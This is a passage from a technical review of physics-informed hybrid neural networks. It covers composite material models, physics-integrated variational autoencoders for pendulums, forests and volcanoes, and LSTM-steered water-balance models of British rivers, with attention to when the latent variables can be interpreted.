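Each 𝒟ⱼ is non-negative because the embedded law obeys the second law of thermodynamics, and each wⱼ is positive, so the sum cannot be negative. Non-negative dissipation is therefore a hard constraint in this network. In the two-point example, this decoder returns 0.5 · ½ · 50 + 1.5 · ½ · 150 = 125 MPa, which matches the stored energy. The guarantee of non-negative dissipation would carry over to the point decoder only if every point received the overall strain unchanged. With the dense and component decoders, each point has several weights, so there is no natural way to add up the points' energies.

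### Accuracy from one to five curves

Maia and colleagues trained every version on one to five random loading histories, with 2 to 30 material points and ten initialisations for each combination. They drew the training curves for each initialisation separately from a pool of 1,000. The test set had 150 other histories.

Without normalisation, the dense, component and point decoders all performed poorly when trained on one or two curves. The sparser decoders almost always had lower errors than the dense one, and small networks reached about 10% error with four curves. With a single training curve, the dense networks overfitted, while the thermodynamically consistent network had an error under 10% and its training and validation errors fell together.

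Normalisation brought the errors of most of the other decoders below 10% with two curves. It also reduced the spread between runs, and adding material points no longer increased the errors. The thermodynamically consistent decoder improved little because it had already performed well.

The normalised point decoder looks most like real averaging, but it hardly improved with more data. Trained on one curve, it had an error of about 13%, much lower than most of the alternatives. With three to four curves, its error was still near 12%, while the others fell below 5%. Its error on the training curves also settled at about 10%, and extra material points made little difference, so the network was underfitting. Maia and colleagues conclude that the constraint is too strong for this decoder.

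A likely reason is that a normalised point decoder cannot predict stresses beyond the yield limit of the pure matrix. The matrix law keeps the stress at every point within that limit, and the set of permitted stresses is convex, so any average of them is also permitted. The decoder's prediction is such an average. A real composite can exceed the limit because its fibres carry part of the load and never yield. The component decoder can also exceed it, since it may draw its x stress mainly from some points and its y stress from others. The embedded law is correct, but the assumption that the whole sample behaves like an average of matrix points is wrong, so more data would not remove the error, as with the leaking tank.

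The count of one training curve also leaves out 150 labelled validation curves. These were used to compare network sizes and to stop training once the validation error had not improved for 400 passes through the training data. Simulating them would take about 11 hours at the speed reported in 2022, and a laboratory with only one measured curve would have no validation set. The thermodynamically consistent network probably depends on these curves least, since it showed no sign of overfitting, but the experiment did not include training without them.

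### Whether the local stresses match the real ones

The full simulation computes the stress everywhere in the matrix, so researchers can check the network's local stresses against it. Maia and colleagues compared the mean and maximum of each stress component over the fictitious points with the same quantities over the simulated matrix. They used networks trained on five curves, without local stresses as labels.

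Without normalisation, every decoder matched the true stresses poorly, however many points it had. With normalisation, the component and point decoders came within about 10% of the true mean stress at best. Only the normalised component decoder also predicted the maximum fairly well, with errors under 20% for the larger networks. Its distribution of local stresses at successive time steps closely resembled the true one.

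The thermodynamically consistent networks were the most accurate on overall stress but matched the local stresses badly, with or without normalisation. Maia and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Accurate overall stresses do not guarantee accurate local ones, because a network with ten points adds up thirty local stress components to produce three overall ones, and many different sets of thirty give the same three. The energy condition rules out some of these sets but does not favour the one that occurs in the matrix. The component decoder uses fixed directions and weights that sum to one, and in this composite those restrictions happened to favour realistic local stresses. Maia and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other materials and that anyone relying on it should check it first.

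### Reading the largest local stress

A realistic latent layer could help predict failure. Engineers have linked failure of such composites to the largest hydrostatic stress in the matrix, meaning the part of the stress that pulls equally in all directions. The overall stress is an average, so this peak can't be recovered from it. The physically recurrent network can estimate the peak without extra weights by computing the hydrostatic stress at each fictitious point and taking the largest value.

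Maia and colleagues tried this with the normalised component decoder, first using networks trained only on overall stress. The error in the peak was about 30% with two training curves. With four to five curves it averaged about 24%, and the best case was about 16%. This tests the meaning of the latent stresses against something that training never used. However, they chose the decoder for its match with the same 150 test histories, so the errors may be slightly understated. The latent stresses clearly contain information about the peak, but not enough to predict failure.

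They then added the true peak stress to the training loss. Training on both targets at once worked better than training the encoder on the peak first and then the decoder on the overall stress, because the decoder alone had too little freedom to correct the overall stress. With ten points and five curves, the error was 7 to 10% on each task. Learning the peak made small networks somewhat less accurate on the overall stress. Larger networks did not lose this accuracy, and they predicted the peak slightly better than networks trained on the peak alone.

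The point with the highest stress changed during a loading history, as the location of the peak does in the real matrix. But once the network is trained on the peak, agreement with it is no longer an independent test of the interpretation. The agreement shows that the network predicts the peak well, but is little evidence about the other local stresses.

### Internal variables that a network learns for itself

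The physically recurrent network takes its internal variables from a known law. When no law is available, a network can learn the variables from overall strain and stress alone. Flaschel, Steinmann and colleagues (2025), in *Convex neural networks learn generalized standard material models*, trained one network for the stored energy and another for the dissipation, with the second law of thermodynamics built in. On synthetic data from five known material models, they found that different energy functions could produce the same behaviour. Maia and colleagues report that a linear mapping could still recover the reference variables from the learned ones.

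In a simpler test from Masi (2026), *Learning inelastic constitutive models from stress–strain data under hard thermodynamic constraints*, the material hardens, meaning that its yield stress rises as plastic strain accumulates. A network with no internal variable beyond the elastic strain had an error of about 142%. Adding one scalar variable with no assigned meaning reduced the error to 0.2%. This variable rose almost steadily during plastic flow and correlated strongly with the accumulated plastic strain, even though the training data never included that strain. Masi still treats the result as one of infinitely many admissible descriptions that fit the same stresses, because the data do not determine the variable's values.

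Raj, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Neural-Network Framework to Learn History-Dependent Constitutive Laws*, worked out how large this family of descriptions is. Their model has internal variables ξ, a stored energy W and a dissipation potential D, a function of the rate ξ̇ that determines how the variables evolve:

σ = ∂W(ε, ξ)/∂ε, ∂D(ξ̇)/∂ξ̇ = −∂W(ε, ξ)/∂ξ

Replace ξ by η = Aξ for any invertible matrix A, and adjust the two functions to match:

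W̃(ε, η) = W(ε, A⁻¹η), D̃(η̇) = D(A⁻¹η̇)

Both sides of the evolution equation are then multiplied by the same matrix, so the equation still holds, and the stress does not change. Stress data therefore cannot distinguish ξ from Aξ.

The converse is the harder theorem. If two such models give the same stress for every loading history, and a smooth invertible function turns the variables of one into those of the other, that function must be linear. A one-variable example shows roughly why. Let η = ξ + ξ³. Then η̇ = (1 + 3ξ²) ξ̇, so the same rate of ξ gives different rates of η at different values of ξ. The dissipation in terms of η would then also depend on the value of ξ, but in this kind of model it may depend only on the rate.

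Raj and colleagues also tested the result on simulated magnesium made of many small crystals. Six internal variables were enough, and the stress error was about 2%. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starts learned visibly different variables. A linear map fitted on the training histories converted one set into the other with a median error of about 3%, on test histories too. The variables are therefore identifiable up to a linear transformation. With six variables, that transformation has 36 free numbers, and no single learned variable can be matched to a physical quantity until some outside measurement fixes them.

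The theorem requires two further conditions. The dissipation potential must be strictly convex, with its minimum at a rate of zero, and the possible loading histories must be able to bring the internal variables to any combination of value and rate within some open region. Raj and colleagues note that rate-independent plasticity, in which the stress does not depend on how fast the load is applied, fails the first condition. They also give an example with more internal variables than strain components, where the loading cannot control all the rates independently and their proof does not apply. Linear recovery may still be possible in both cases, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

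The composite matrix meets neither condition. Its law is rate-independent, and a network with ten material points has far more internal variables than the three components of overall strain. Embedding the law labels each of these variables as the plastic strain of a point, but no theorem guarantees that overall stress can determine their values. Maia and colleagues found that the average plastic strain of the fictitious points matched that of the simulated matrix much less closely than the stresses did, even with normalised decoders.

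## Latent variables tied to the parameters of a simulator

The composite networks learned from pairs of strain and stress, but often one half of the pair is missing. For example, a satellite records the light that a forest reflects, but nobody has measured the leaves. If scientists have a simulator that computes reflected light from leaf properties, a network that contains the simulator can learn to infer the leaf properties from the light without any labels for them. However, most simulators are incomplete, and a neural network that supplies the missing part can also take over the part the simulator already models correctly.

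### Autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together to reproduce an input. The encoder turns an observation x, say fifty successive angles of a swinging pendulum, into a few latent variables z. The decoder turns z back into fifty angles x̂. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² and needs no labels because the input is also the target. z has far fewer numbers than x, so it can hold only what distinguishes one recording from another. If the recordings differ only in frequency and starting angle, two latent variables are enough.

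In a variational autoencoder, the encoder returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent variable, and the decoder receives a random draw from that normal distribution. The modeller also chooses a prior p(z), the distribution that the latent variables should follow overall, usually a standard normal. Training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

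Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution. The first term increases with reconstruction accuracy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. With a standard normal prior, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) for each variable. This is zero when the encoder returns the prior, which carries no information about x, and about 3.8 when μ = 2 and σ = 0.1. Precise latent values therefore lower the ELBO unless they improve the reconstruction enough to compensate.

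### Why the data cannot name the latent variables

Researchers hoped that each latent variable would come to represent one underlying factor, such as the frequency or the starting angle. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that unsupervised learning cannot guarantee this without some inductive bias in the model or the data. *Adversarial disentanglement by backpropagation with physics-informed variational autoencoder* (Koune and Cicirello, 2025) cites their work on this point.

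The idea of the proof is a rotation. Suppose two independent factors z₁ and z₂, both standard normal, produce the data through a decoder g. Define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The rotated variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent and standard normal, because rotation does not change the distribution of (z₁, z₂). A second decoder that undoes the rotation and then applies g produces exactly the same data from u as g produces from z, but u₁ and u₂ each mix both original factors. Someone who sees only the data cannot tell which pair produced them, and more data do not help. Other angles work too, so there are infinitely many such pairs. For factors with other distributions, the proof converts each factor to a normal one, rotates, and converts back.

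The argument requires a decoder that can undo the rotation, which a simulator cannot do. If the decoder solves the pendulum equation with z₁ as the frequency, replacing z₁ with a mixture of frequency and starting angle produces a different motion. The simulator is therefore the inductive bias, and it fixes the meaning of z₁ only to the extent that the equation is correct.

### How a correction can take over

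Takeishi and Kalousis (2021), in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*, designed an autoencoder for incomplete simulators. In their main example, a pendulum's angle θ follows

θ̈ + ω² sin θ + ξθ̇ − u(t) = 0

where each dot is a time derivative, ω is the frequency, ξ the friction coefficient and u an external force. The modeller knows only the first two terms. The decoder solves

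θ̈ + z_P² sin θ + f_A(θ, z_A) = 0

in which the latent variable z_P stands for ω, and a neural network f_A with its own latent variables z_A stands for everything missing. A second small network adjusts the solved curve. The solver is differentiable, so the reconstruction error can train the encoder through it.

A simpler pendulum shows why reconstruction error alone is not enough. Let the swings be small, so that sin θ ≈ θ, and let there be friction but no external force. With ω = 2 and ξ = 0.4, the true motion is

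θ̈ = −4θ − 0.4θ̇

Suppose a damped oscillator follows θ̈ = −4θ − 0.4θ̇, and we fit it with θ̈ = −z²θ + c, where z is meant to be the frequency and the correction c may depend on angle and speed in any way. The fit is perfect when z = 2 and c = −0.4θ̇, so that the correction is the friction. But it is also perfect when z = 3 and c = 5θ − 0.4θ̇, or for any other z when c = (z² − 4)θ − 0.4θ̇. The loss is zero in every case, so it can't determine the frequency. The same problem can arise without a correction term, because a network that can vary the simulator's parameters over time can also cancel the physical part.

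An obvious remedy is to prefer the smallest correction, measured by the integral of c² over the whole motion. If the pendulum starts at rest at an angle of one unit, this integral is 35.3 for z = 3 and 0.80 for z = 2, with a minimum of 0.77 at z = 1.96. Penalizing it therefore brings the frequency to within 2% of the true value. The remaining error arises because friction is slightly correlated with the restoring force as the swing dies away.

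The remedy works here because changing the frequency z cannot reproduce the effect of friction. If the unmodelled part were instead a weak spring that adds −θ to the acceleration, the known physics could account for it with z = √5 ≈ 2.24. The smallest correction would then be zero, and the estimated frequency would include the spring's effect.

### What each penalty does

Takeishi and Kalousis minimise

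−ELBO + α·R_PPC + β·R_DA,1 + γ·R_DA,2

The ELBO covers both groups of latent variables, and the prior for z_P reflects what modellers know about the physical parameter.

R_PPC limits the correction by penalizing the difference between the full model and a physics-only version, in which a simple baseline replaces each neural network (for the pendulum's equation, the baseline is a correction of zero). When the noise is normal, the main part of R_PPC is the mean squared difference between the two predictions. Its other terms repeat the divergence terms from the ELBO, so R_PPC also pulls the latent variables more strongly towards their priors.

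The loss term R_DA,2 ties the encoder to the simulator. During training, the method draws random parameter values, runs the physics-only simulator on them, and penalises the encoder for failing to recover them from the simulated curves. The drawn values serve as labels, so this step needs no manual labelling. However, the simulated curves include no friction or external force, so they look different from real recordings. The encoder therefore has two stages. The first turns a recording into the curve the physics-only simulator would have produced, and the second infers the parameter from that curve. R_DA,1 trains the first stage by comparing its output with a physics-only simulation at the inferred parameter.

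### Errors with and without the penalties

The pendulum experiment used 1,000 training sequences, each with 50 angles over 2.5 seconds and a random frequency, friction, force and starting angle. A second experiment used data on a quantity, such as heat, that diffuses and drifts along a line. The simulator included the diffusion, with coefficient a, but not the drift. Both data sets were synthetic, so the inferred parameters could be compared with the true ones. The table gives mean absolute errors on test data, averaged over 20 runs.

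| Model | Pendulum: reconstruction | Pendulum: ω | Diffusion: reconstruction | Diffusion: a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network only | 0.438 | – | 0.0396 | – |
| Physics only | 1.55 | 0.232 | 0.393 | 0.0103 |
| Hybrid, no penalties | 0.370 | 1.04 | 0.0404 | 0.258 |
| Hybrid, all penalties | 0.363 | 0.229 | 0.0437 | 0.0095 |
| Hybrid without R_PPC | 0.396 | 0.889 | 0.0461 | 0.0444 |
| Hybrid without R_DA,1 | 0.372 | 0.223 | 0.0747 | 0.199 |
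| Hybrid without R_DA,2 | 0.381 | 0.276 | 0.0588 | 0.0548 |

Without penalties, the hybrid reconstructed the pendulum about as well as with them, but its inferred frequency was off by 1.04 on average. The true frequencies were spread evenly between 0.785 and 3.14, so always guessing the midpoint would give an error of 0.59. For the diffusion coefficient, guessing the midpoint would give an error of 0.0225, less than a tenth of the unpenalised hybrid's. The reconstruction error did not show that the inferred parameters were worse than a constant guess. For the pendulum, R_PPC accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the frequency. For diffusion, removing any one of the penalties made the estimated coefficient less accurate than the midpoint.

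The physics-only model recovered both parameters about as accurately as the full hybrid. In these two systems, the neural correction improved the fit but not the parameter estimates. The incomplete simulator alone would have been enough to estimate the frequency.

Takeishi and Kalousis continued the predictions past the end of the training sequences, which lasted 2.5 seconds for the pendulum and 1 second for diffusion. In their plotted examples, the penalised hybrid kept following the true pendulum, while a network with a differential-equation solver but no pendulum equation did not. For diffusion, only the penalised hybrid extrapolated adequately. The physics-only model lacked the drift, and the unpenalised hybrid had the wrong coefficient. They didn't report the extrapolation errors, so the size of the advantage is unknown. When they changed z_P and held z_A fixed, the penalised hybrid's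 curves matched the true motion at the new frequency better than the unpenalised hybrid's.

The weights were hard to transfer between problems, with γ set to 0.1 for the pendulum and 1,000,000 for diffusion. Changing a weight tenfold in either direction did little harm, but Takeishi and Kalousis selected the weights by reconstruction error, which barely reflects whether the parameters are right.

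They also tested the method on two real data sets. For 400 training images of galaxies, the simulator was a standard formula for how brightness falls off from the centre, with parameters for intensity, size and angle. Changing the angle by hand produced sensible rotated galaxies only when the objective included R_PPC. For recordings of people walking, the physical part was a trained network with the structure of Hamiltonian mechanics, so its latent variables had no specific physical names. They did not compare the latent variables with independent measurements in either case. They also did not vary the number of training examples, so the experiments do not test data efficiency.

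### Restricting what the correction can know

Koune and Cicirello limit the information that reaches the correction. They divide the latent variables into z_x for the parameters of the physical model, z_c for surroundings such as temperature, and z_y for damage to the structure. The decoder adds two parts:

x̂ = f(z_x) + g(z_c, z_y)

where f is the known model and g a neural network. Two more networks predict the recorded temperature from z_c and the recorded damage from z_y, so training requires labels for both.

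Even with those labels, g captured most of the effect of moving the load along a simulated beam, although load position is an input to f. Koune and Cicirello therefore put a gradient reversal layer in front of g. It passes values forward unchanged but multiplies the derivatives passed back during training by −λ. The weights of g still learn to reduce the reconstruction error, while the encoder receives g's derivatives with the sign reversed. This removes from z_c and z_y anything that only helps to reconstruct x. Information about temperature and damage remains, because the derivatives from the other two networks are not reversed. In the beam example, this moved the effect of the load position back into the physical variables.

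The effect of the reversal depends on its strength, λ. In tests on a simulated mass on a spring, the physical model ignored friction, temperature and small differences in starting position. Linear probes tested which group of latent variables carried information about each true factor. With ordinary training, z_c and z_y contained information about the mass and the starting position. A small positive λ removed this information, but with λ near 1, the encoder failed to capture any of the factors.

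Koune and Cicirello simulated all three of their test systems, so they had no independent measurements. Their probes test only whether a latent variable carries information about the true value, not whether it matches that value. They warn that the physical variables may not be accurate, because the method is designed to let them absorb as much as they can. In the spring system, the stiffness is 1 N/m at 20 °C and rises by 0.01 N/m for each degree of cooling, but the physical model keeps it at 1 N/m. At 0 °C the true stiffness is 1.2 N/m, so the model can reproduce the period only with a mass 17% too low.

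In their third example, they tried to predict damage in a population of simulated bridges. The method did no better than ordinary data-driven models, and a Gaussian process with far fewer parameters did best. They did not investigate whether the built-in physics reduced the amount of data needed.

### Restricting the correction to a few patterns

She, Blake and colleagues, in *PILA*, work with real observations of forests and a volcano, and limit the number of patterns that the correction can combine:

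x̂ = F(z) + s · (a₁b₁ + … + a_r b_r)

F is the simulator. The patterns b₁ to b_r are the same for every observation, the coefficients a₁ to a_r differ between observations, and s is an overall scale. The rank of the correction is the number of patterns r, which is small compared with the number of values in an observation. One penalty keeps the patterns distinct, and another keeps the physical variables away from the ends of their plausible ranges.

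Two positioning stations, one north and one south of a volcano, illustrate how this separates causes. If a seasonal change moves both stations 8 mm north and rising magma pushes each 5 mm away from the volcano, the northern station moves 13 mm north and the southern one 3 mm north. A single correction pattern that moves both stations equally can account for the 8 mm but not for the stations moving apart, so the volcano model has to account for the remaining movement. A penalty on the size of the correction works less well here, because the seasonal movement is larger than the volcanic one and a small correction could not account for it.

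The real data came from Akutan, a volcano in Alaska, where 12 stations recorded their positions on 6,525 days from 2006 to 2024. The simulator was the Mogi model, which computes how the ground moves when a point source at some depth changes volume. With four patterns, the network found the known inflation of 2008 and estimated that the source grew by 3.7 million cubic metres at a mean depth of 9.35 km, in a fairly steady location. She and colleagues also adapted the galaxy model of Takeishi and Kalousis as a baseline, but its estimated source moved around and it captured the inflation only weakly.

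Too small a correction also distorted the physical variables. With a single pattern, the correction could barely represent the seasons, and the inferred magma source showed a false seasonal movement. She and colleagues had no direct measurements of the magma to check their estimates against. The estimates agree with earlier studies, but those also inferred the source from surface movements at the same volcano, and the main comparison study fitted the same Mogi model. The agreement therefore supports using the network in place of the earlier, more laborious processing, but it is weak evidence that the estimated depth is right.

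### Comparison with measurements on the ground

The forest study had independent measurements. Its simulator uses seven variables, including chlorophyll, leaf area, and the share of ground under tree crowns, to compute the light a forest reflects. The observations were satellite spectra with 11 bands, and the correction had two patterns. On nearly 18,000 Austrian spectra, the baseline reconstructed the light slightly better but often put variables at the limits of their ranges, for example by predicting leaves with no dry matter. When She and colleagues removed the correction from their own model, its variables also drifted to the limits.

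In early July 2018, field workers measured four of the seven variables at 42 sites in Wytham Woods, England. The table compares these measurements with estimates from a satellite image taken within days of the fieldwork. Errors are mean absolute errors, given as a fraction of each variable's allowed range.

| Variable | Measured mean | Baseline mean | Baseline error | PILA mean | PILA error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
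| Chlorophyll | 36.6 | 27.8 | 0.160 | 34.4 | 0.097 |
| Crown cover | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.207 | 0.89 | 0.121 |
| Leaf area, canopy | 3.42 | 2.20 | 0.249 | 2.72 | 0.159 |
| Leaf area, undergrowth | 1.61 | 2.95 | 0.515 | 2.07 | 0.366 |

PILA's errors are 29 to 42% lower than the baseline's. She et al. report a 40 to 71% improvement, which is how much higher the baseline's errors are than PILA's. The comparison also depends on how well they adapted the baseline to a problem it was not designed for.

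PILA's estimates of chlorophyll and crown cover are reasonably close to the measurements, but its estimates of leaf area are not. Its error for undergrowth leaf area is 0.366, whereas always guessing the middle of the range would give 0.25 if the true values were spread evenly. She et al. trace this to the simulator. More leaves in either layer darken the red band in much the same way, so the two layers are hard to tell apart from one spectrum. The undergrowth also becomes harder to see as the crowns close. When crown cover rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the average sensitivity of the red band to undergrowth leaf area falls from 0.394 to 0.115, and under dense crowns it approaches zero. Wytham Woods in July has dense crowns and about 80% cover, so the satellite receives almost no light from the plants underneath.

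## River flow predicted by a water-balance model that a network steers

The hybrids for pendulums, forests and volcanoes keep the neural correction separate from the simulator, so researchers can measure the correction and limit it. In many hybrid river models, the network instead sets the parameters of a water-balance model and can change them every day, so those parameters have to compensate for whatever the water-balance model lacks. Hydrologists have tested this design on hundreds of rivers with decades of daily flow records. One group also replaced the water-balance model with a deliberately wrong one to see how much the physics contributed.

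### A river basin as a set of buckets

A river basin is the land that drains to one point on a river. Hydrologists express the water in it as a depth in millimetres, spread over the whole basin. The simplest model treats the basin as one bucket. Rain P fills it. It loses water through the river flow Q and through evapotranspiration ET, meaning evaporation plus the water that plants give off. If S is the stored water, conservation of mass gives

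dS/dt = P − ET − Q

and the model adds a rule for the outflow, for example Q = S/k. The recession constant k, measured in days, sets how slowly the bucket drains. With 60 mm in store and k = 20 days, the river carries 3 mm a day at first. After 20 days without rain or evaporation, the flow has fallen to 37% of that.

Real basins also hold snow, soil water and groundwater, which release water at different speeds. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, used the Simple Hydrological Model (SHM), which has five storages and eight parameters. Snow stays in its own storage until it melts. When more water arrives in a day than a threshold allows, the excess goes to a fast-flow storage. The rest enters the unsaturated zone, the soil above the groundwater, where plants draw on it. Of the water q_in that enters, the soil passes on

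q_out = q_in · (S_u/S_max)^β

where S_u is the water in the soil and S_max the most it can hold. If the soil is half full and β = 2, a quarter of the incoming water passes through. If it is full, all of it does. The model then divides this water between an interflow storage and a slower baseflow storage, and the river flow is the sum of what the fast-flow, interflow and baseflow storages release. Hydrologists normally calibrate such a model by adjusting its parameters until the simulated flow resembles the measured flow, and then leave them fixed.

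### A network with a memory, and the hybrid

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, the cell state c, from each step to the next. On day t it computes

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t, h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list g_t holds candidate new content, computed from the day's weather and the previous day's output h_{t−1}, which researchers call the hidden state. The forget gate f_t, the input gate i_t and the output gate o_t are trained functions of the same inputs, with values between 0 and 1. They determine how much old content stays, how much new content enters and how much of the cell state shows in the output. With a forget gate of 0.99, 37% of a stored value remains after 100 days. For a river, a final linear layer turns h_t into a predicted flow.

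Acuña Espinoza and colleagues point out that each cell resembles a bucket, with gates in place of fixed drainage rates. But a cell's content has no unit and can be negative, and nothing forces the cells' gains and losses to balance the rainfall.

In the hybrid, the LSTM predicts parameters instead of flow. Its last layer returns eight numbers a day, one for each SHM parameter, and the model converts each number u_j into a parameter θ_j by

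θ_j = min_j + sigmoid(u_j) · (max_j − min_j)

The sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1, so every parameter stays within limits that the researchers chose from the hydrological literature. Without such limits, the LSTM could not find parameters that gave a working river model. SHM then runs for the day with these parameters and the measured rain. The training loss compares only the simulated and measured river flow, with no penalty for changing the parameters. The error passes back through the bucket equations to the LSTM's weights, as it does through the Arrhenius formula.

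### British rivers and a deliberately wrong model

Hydrologists usually score a prediction by its Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

NSE = 1 − Σ(Q_t − Q̂_t)² / Σ(Q_t − Q̄)²

Here Q_t is the measured flow on day t, Q̂_t the predicted flow and Q̄ the mean measured flow. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a model that always predicts the mean scores 0. An NSE of 0.87 means the mean squared error is 13% of the variance of the flow. Because the errors are squared, floods affect the score much more than dry spells.

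Acuña Espinoza and colleagues trained their models on flow records from 669 British basins for 1980 to 1997 and tested them on records for 1998 to 2008. The inputs were daily rainfall, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (the amount that would evaporate if water were plentiful), and 22 fixed attributes of each basin. They trained one network on all basins at once but calibrated the unaided SHM separately for each basin.

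They then replaced SHM with two other structures. One was a single bucket with two parameters, the recession constant k and a factor α that scales evapotranspiration. The other, called NonSense, has no fast-flow storage and sends all water first through the baseflow storage, which is the slowest groundwater storage, then through the interflow storage, and last through the soil. It serves as a control, like random wiring in a network built from gene pathways.

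| Scientific model | Median NSE, unaided | Median NSE, steered by an LSTM | Median correlation with reference soil moisture, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| None (plain LSTM) | – | 0.87 | 0.90, read out by a probe |

Steering improved every model, but none of the hybrids beat the plain LSTM. The scientific models' scores spanned a range of 0.25 without the LSTM and 0.06 with it. Their order also changed. With the LSTM, the single bucket, which has hardly any structure, scored 0.02 higher than the realistic model, which scored 0.04 higher than the implausible one. The steered NonSense model outperformed the calibrated SHM in 60% of the basins. Ranking hybrids by accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge which scientific model describes the basin, and Acuña Espinoza and colleagues advise against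 it. When they repeated the comparison on 60 near-natural basins, where human use of water hardly affects the flow, the unaided SHM again scored well below all three hybrids.

The single bucket does well because choosing k daily leaves the flow almost unconstrained. Since k can range from 1 to 500 days, a store of 60 mm can produce an outflow Q = S/k of anywhere from 0.12 to 60 mm a day. To produce a flow of 7 mm, the network only has to return k = 60/7 ≈ 8.6. It does not receive S as an input, but it can estimate S from the past weather. The remaining constraint is the long-run balance, since the bucket cannot release more water than has entered it. The factor α, which ranges from 0 to 1.5, loosens that constraint too.

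The long-run water balance still made predictions worse in some basins. The plain LSTM had an NSE below zero in 3 basins, and the SHM hybrid in 44. Of these 44, 37 were also the worst basins for the SHM alone, which suggests faulty input data. An LSTM can learn to correct for rainfall records that are too high or too low, but a model that conserves the recorded rain cannot.

### Why agreement on soil moisture is weak evidence

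Hydrologists often defend hybrids by pointing out that their storages have names and units. The SHM hybrid was not trained on soil moisture data, but the level of its soil storage should follow soil moisture. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared this level with ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions made by running a physical model with past weather. They tested all four soil depths in the data set and reported the one that agreed best, 28 to 100 cm, where the median correlation was 0.86.

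The hybrid's 0.86 is weak evidence that it represents soil water correctly, because the single bucket, which has no separate soil storage, reached 0.82 and the implausible model reached 0.85. The SHM without the network also reached 0.86, so the network had not improved the soil storage. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues attribute the high values to the rainfall and evapotranspiration that drive all the models. British soils are wet in winter and dry in summer, and almost any storage that gains rain and loses evaporation will follow the same cycle.

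Such a correlation is easy to reach even with the wrong drainage rate. Suppose two buckets receive the same water input, which follows a smooth yearly cycle, and drain with recession constants k of 30 and 90 days. The level of each bucket lags behind the input by an angle of arctan(2πk/365), or 27° and 57°. The correlation between the two levels is the cosine of the difference, cos 30° ≈ 0.87, so a bucket that drains three times too slowly still correlates at 0.87 with the correct one. Correlation also ignores scale, so a storage holding ten times too much water would give the same value. Daily weather makes real soil moisture less regular than this, but it also affects every model at the same time.

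The evidence that the SHM hybrid's soil physics is realistic is thus its 0.01 margin over the implausible hybrid. Comparing absolute amounts of water, or behaviour in unusual years, might distinguish the two models better.

The 0.90 in the table comes from Lees and colleagues, who trained a probe to read soil moisture from the cell states of a plain LSTM. The probe did better than the hybrid mainly in basins where the hybrid did badly. Unlike the hybrid, it had the advantage of training on soil moisture labels. But a linear probe needs few labels, so a hybrid's access to unmeasured variables is less distinctive than it seems. However, Modgil's fluid experiments showed that a probe can read a quantity from a network even when that quantity plays no part in the network's prediction.

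How the parameters change over time is more informative. In one basin, S_max and β rose in dry seasons and fell in wet ones, and the baseflow parameter also varied with the seasons. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues consider such changes physically reasonable, since water moves more slowly through dry soil. In another basin, where steering had raised the NSE from 0.73 to 0.90, most of the parameters fluctuated rapidly. The researchers think these fluctuations compensate for processes that SHM lacks.

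### The entropy diagnostic

Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, turned this observation into a measurement. A perfect scientific model would reproduce the flow with constant parameters, so the LSTM would not need to steer it. The more the LSTM has to vary the parameters, the worse the scientific model presumably fits the basin.

They tested the idea on artificial flow data, generated by driving a single storage with real British weather. The storage had the outflow rule Q = S^β/k, with β = 1.2, k = 24 and an evaporation factor α of 0.8. They then trained hybrids with different structures on this flow. Given the true structure, the LSTM recovered all three values and kept them almost constant. Given one linear storage, or two in a row, it varied the recession constants, raising them at low flow and lowering them at high flow. All the hybrids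 fitted the flow almost perfectly, so the true structure could not be identified from accuracy.

To quantify the variation, they use differential entropy:

H = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx

where p is the distribution of a variable's values over the test period. If the values are spread evenly over an interval of width w, then H = ln w. For a parameter scaled to lie between 0 and 1, using the whole range gives 0, staying within a tenth of it gives −2.3, and staying within a hundredth gives −4.6. Lower entropy means a steadier parameter.

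Comparing the entropy of the parameters was misleading because the entropies of independent parameters add up. An extra parameter that stays within a hundredth of its range lowers the total by 4.6. One hybrid had the true structure plus an unnecessary threshold, which the LSTM kept at zero. Its total entropy was lower than that of the hybrid with exactly the true structure. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states instead. Every network in a comparison has the same number of hidden states, ten in the artificial tests and 64 for the British rivers, and all lie between −1 and 1.

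A distribution in 64 dimensions is too sparse for a histogram. The researchers instead treat each day's hidden states as a point and estimate the entropy from the distances between points:

H ≈ ψ(N) − ψ(m) + ln V + (d/N) Σ ln ρ_i

Here N is the number of days, d the number of hidden states, ρ_i the distance from day i's point to its m-th nearest neighbour, and V the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The digamma function, ψ, is close to the logarithm for large numbers. If the hidden states barely change, the distances are small and the entropy is low.

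The reference value is the entropy of a plain LSTM with the same number of hidden states, trained on the same flow. A hybrid's entropy is below this value if the scientific model has made the task easier, and above it if the model has made the task harder. In the artificial tests, entropy was lowest for the true structure, still below the reference for the true structure with a spare threshold, and above it for the two wrong structures. The last step is to plot the parameters and storages over time, because low entropy does not prove that the model works as its designers intended.

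### A basin where the network bypassed two storages

In British basin 73014, the steered NonSense model had the lowest entropy, below the plain LSTM, and the steered SHM had the highest. Judged by entropy alone, the implausible NonSense model would be the best description of the basin.

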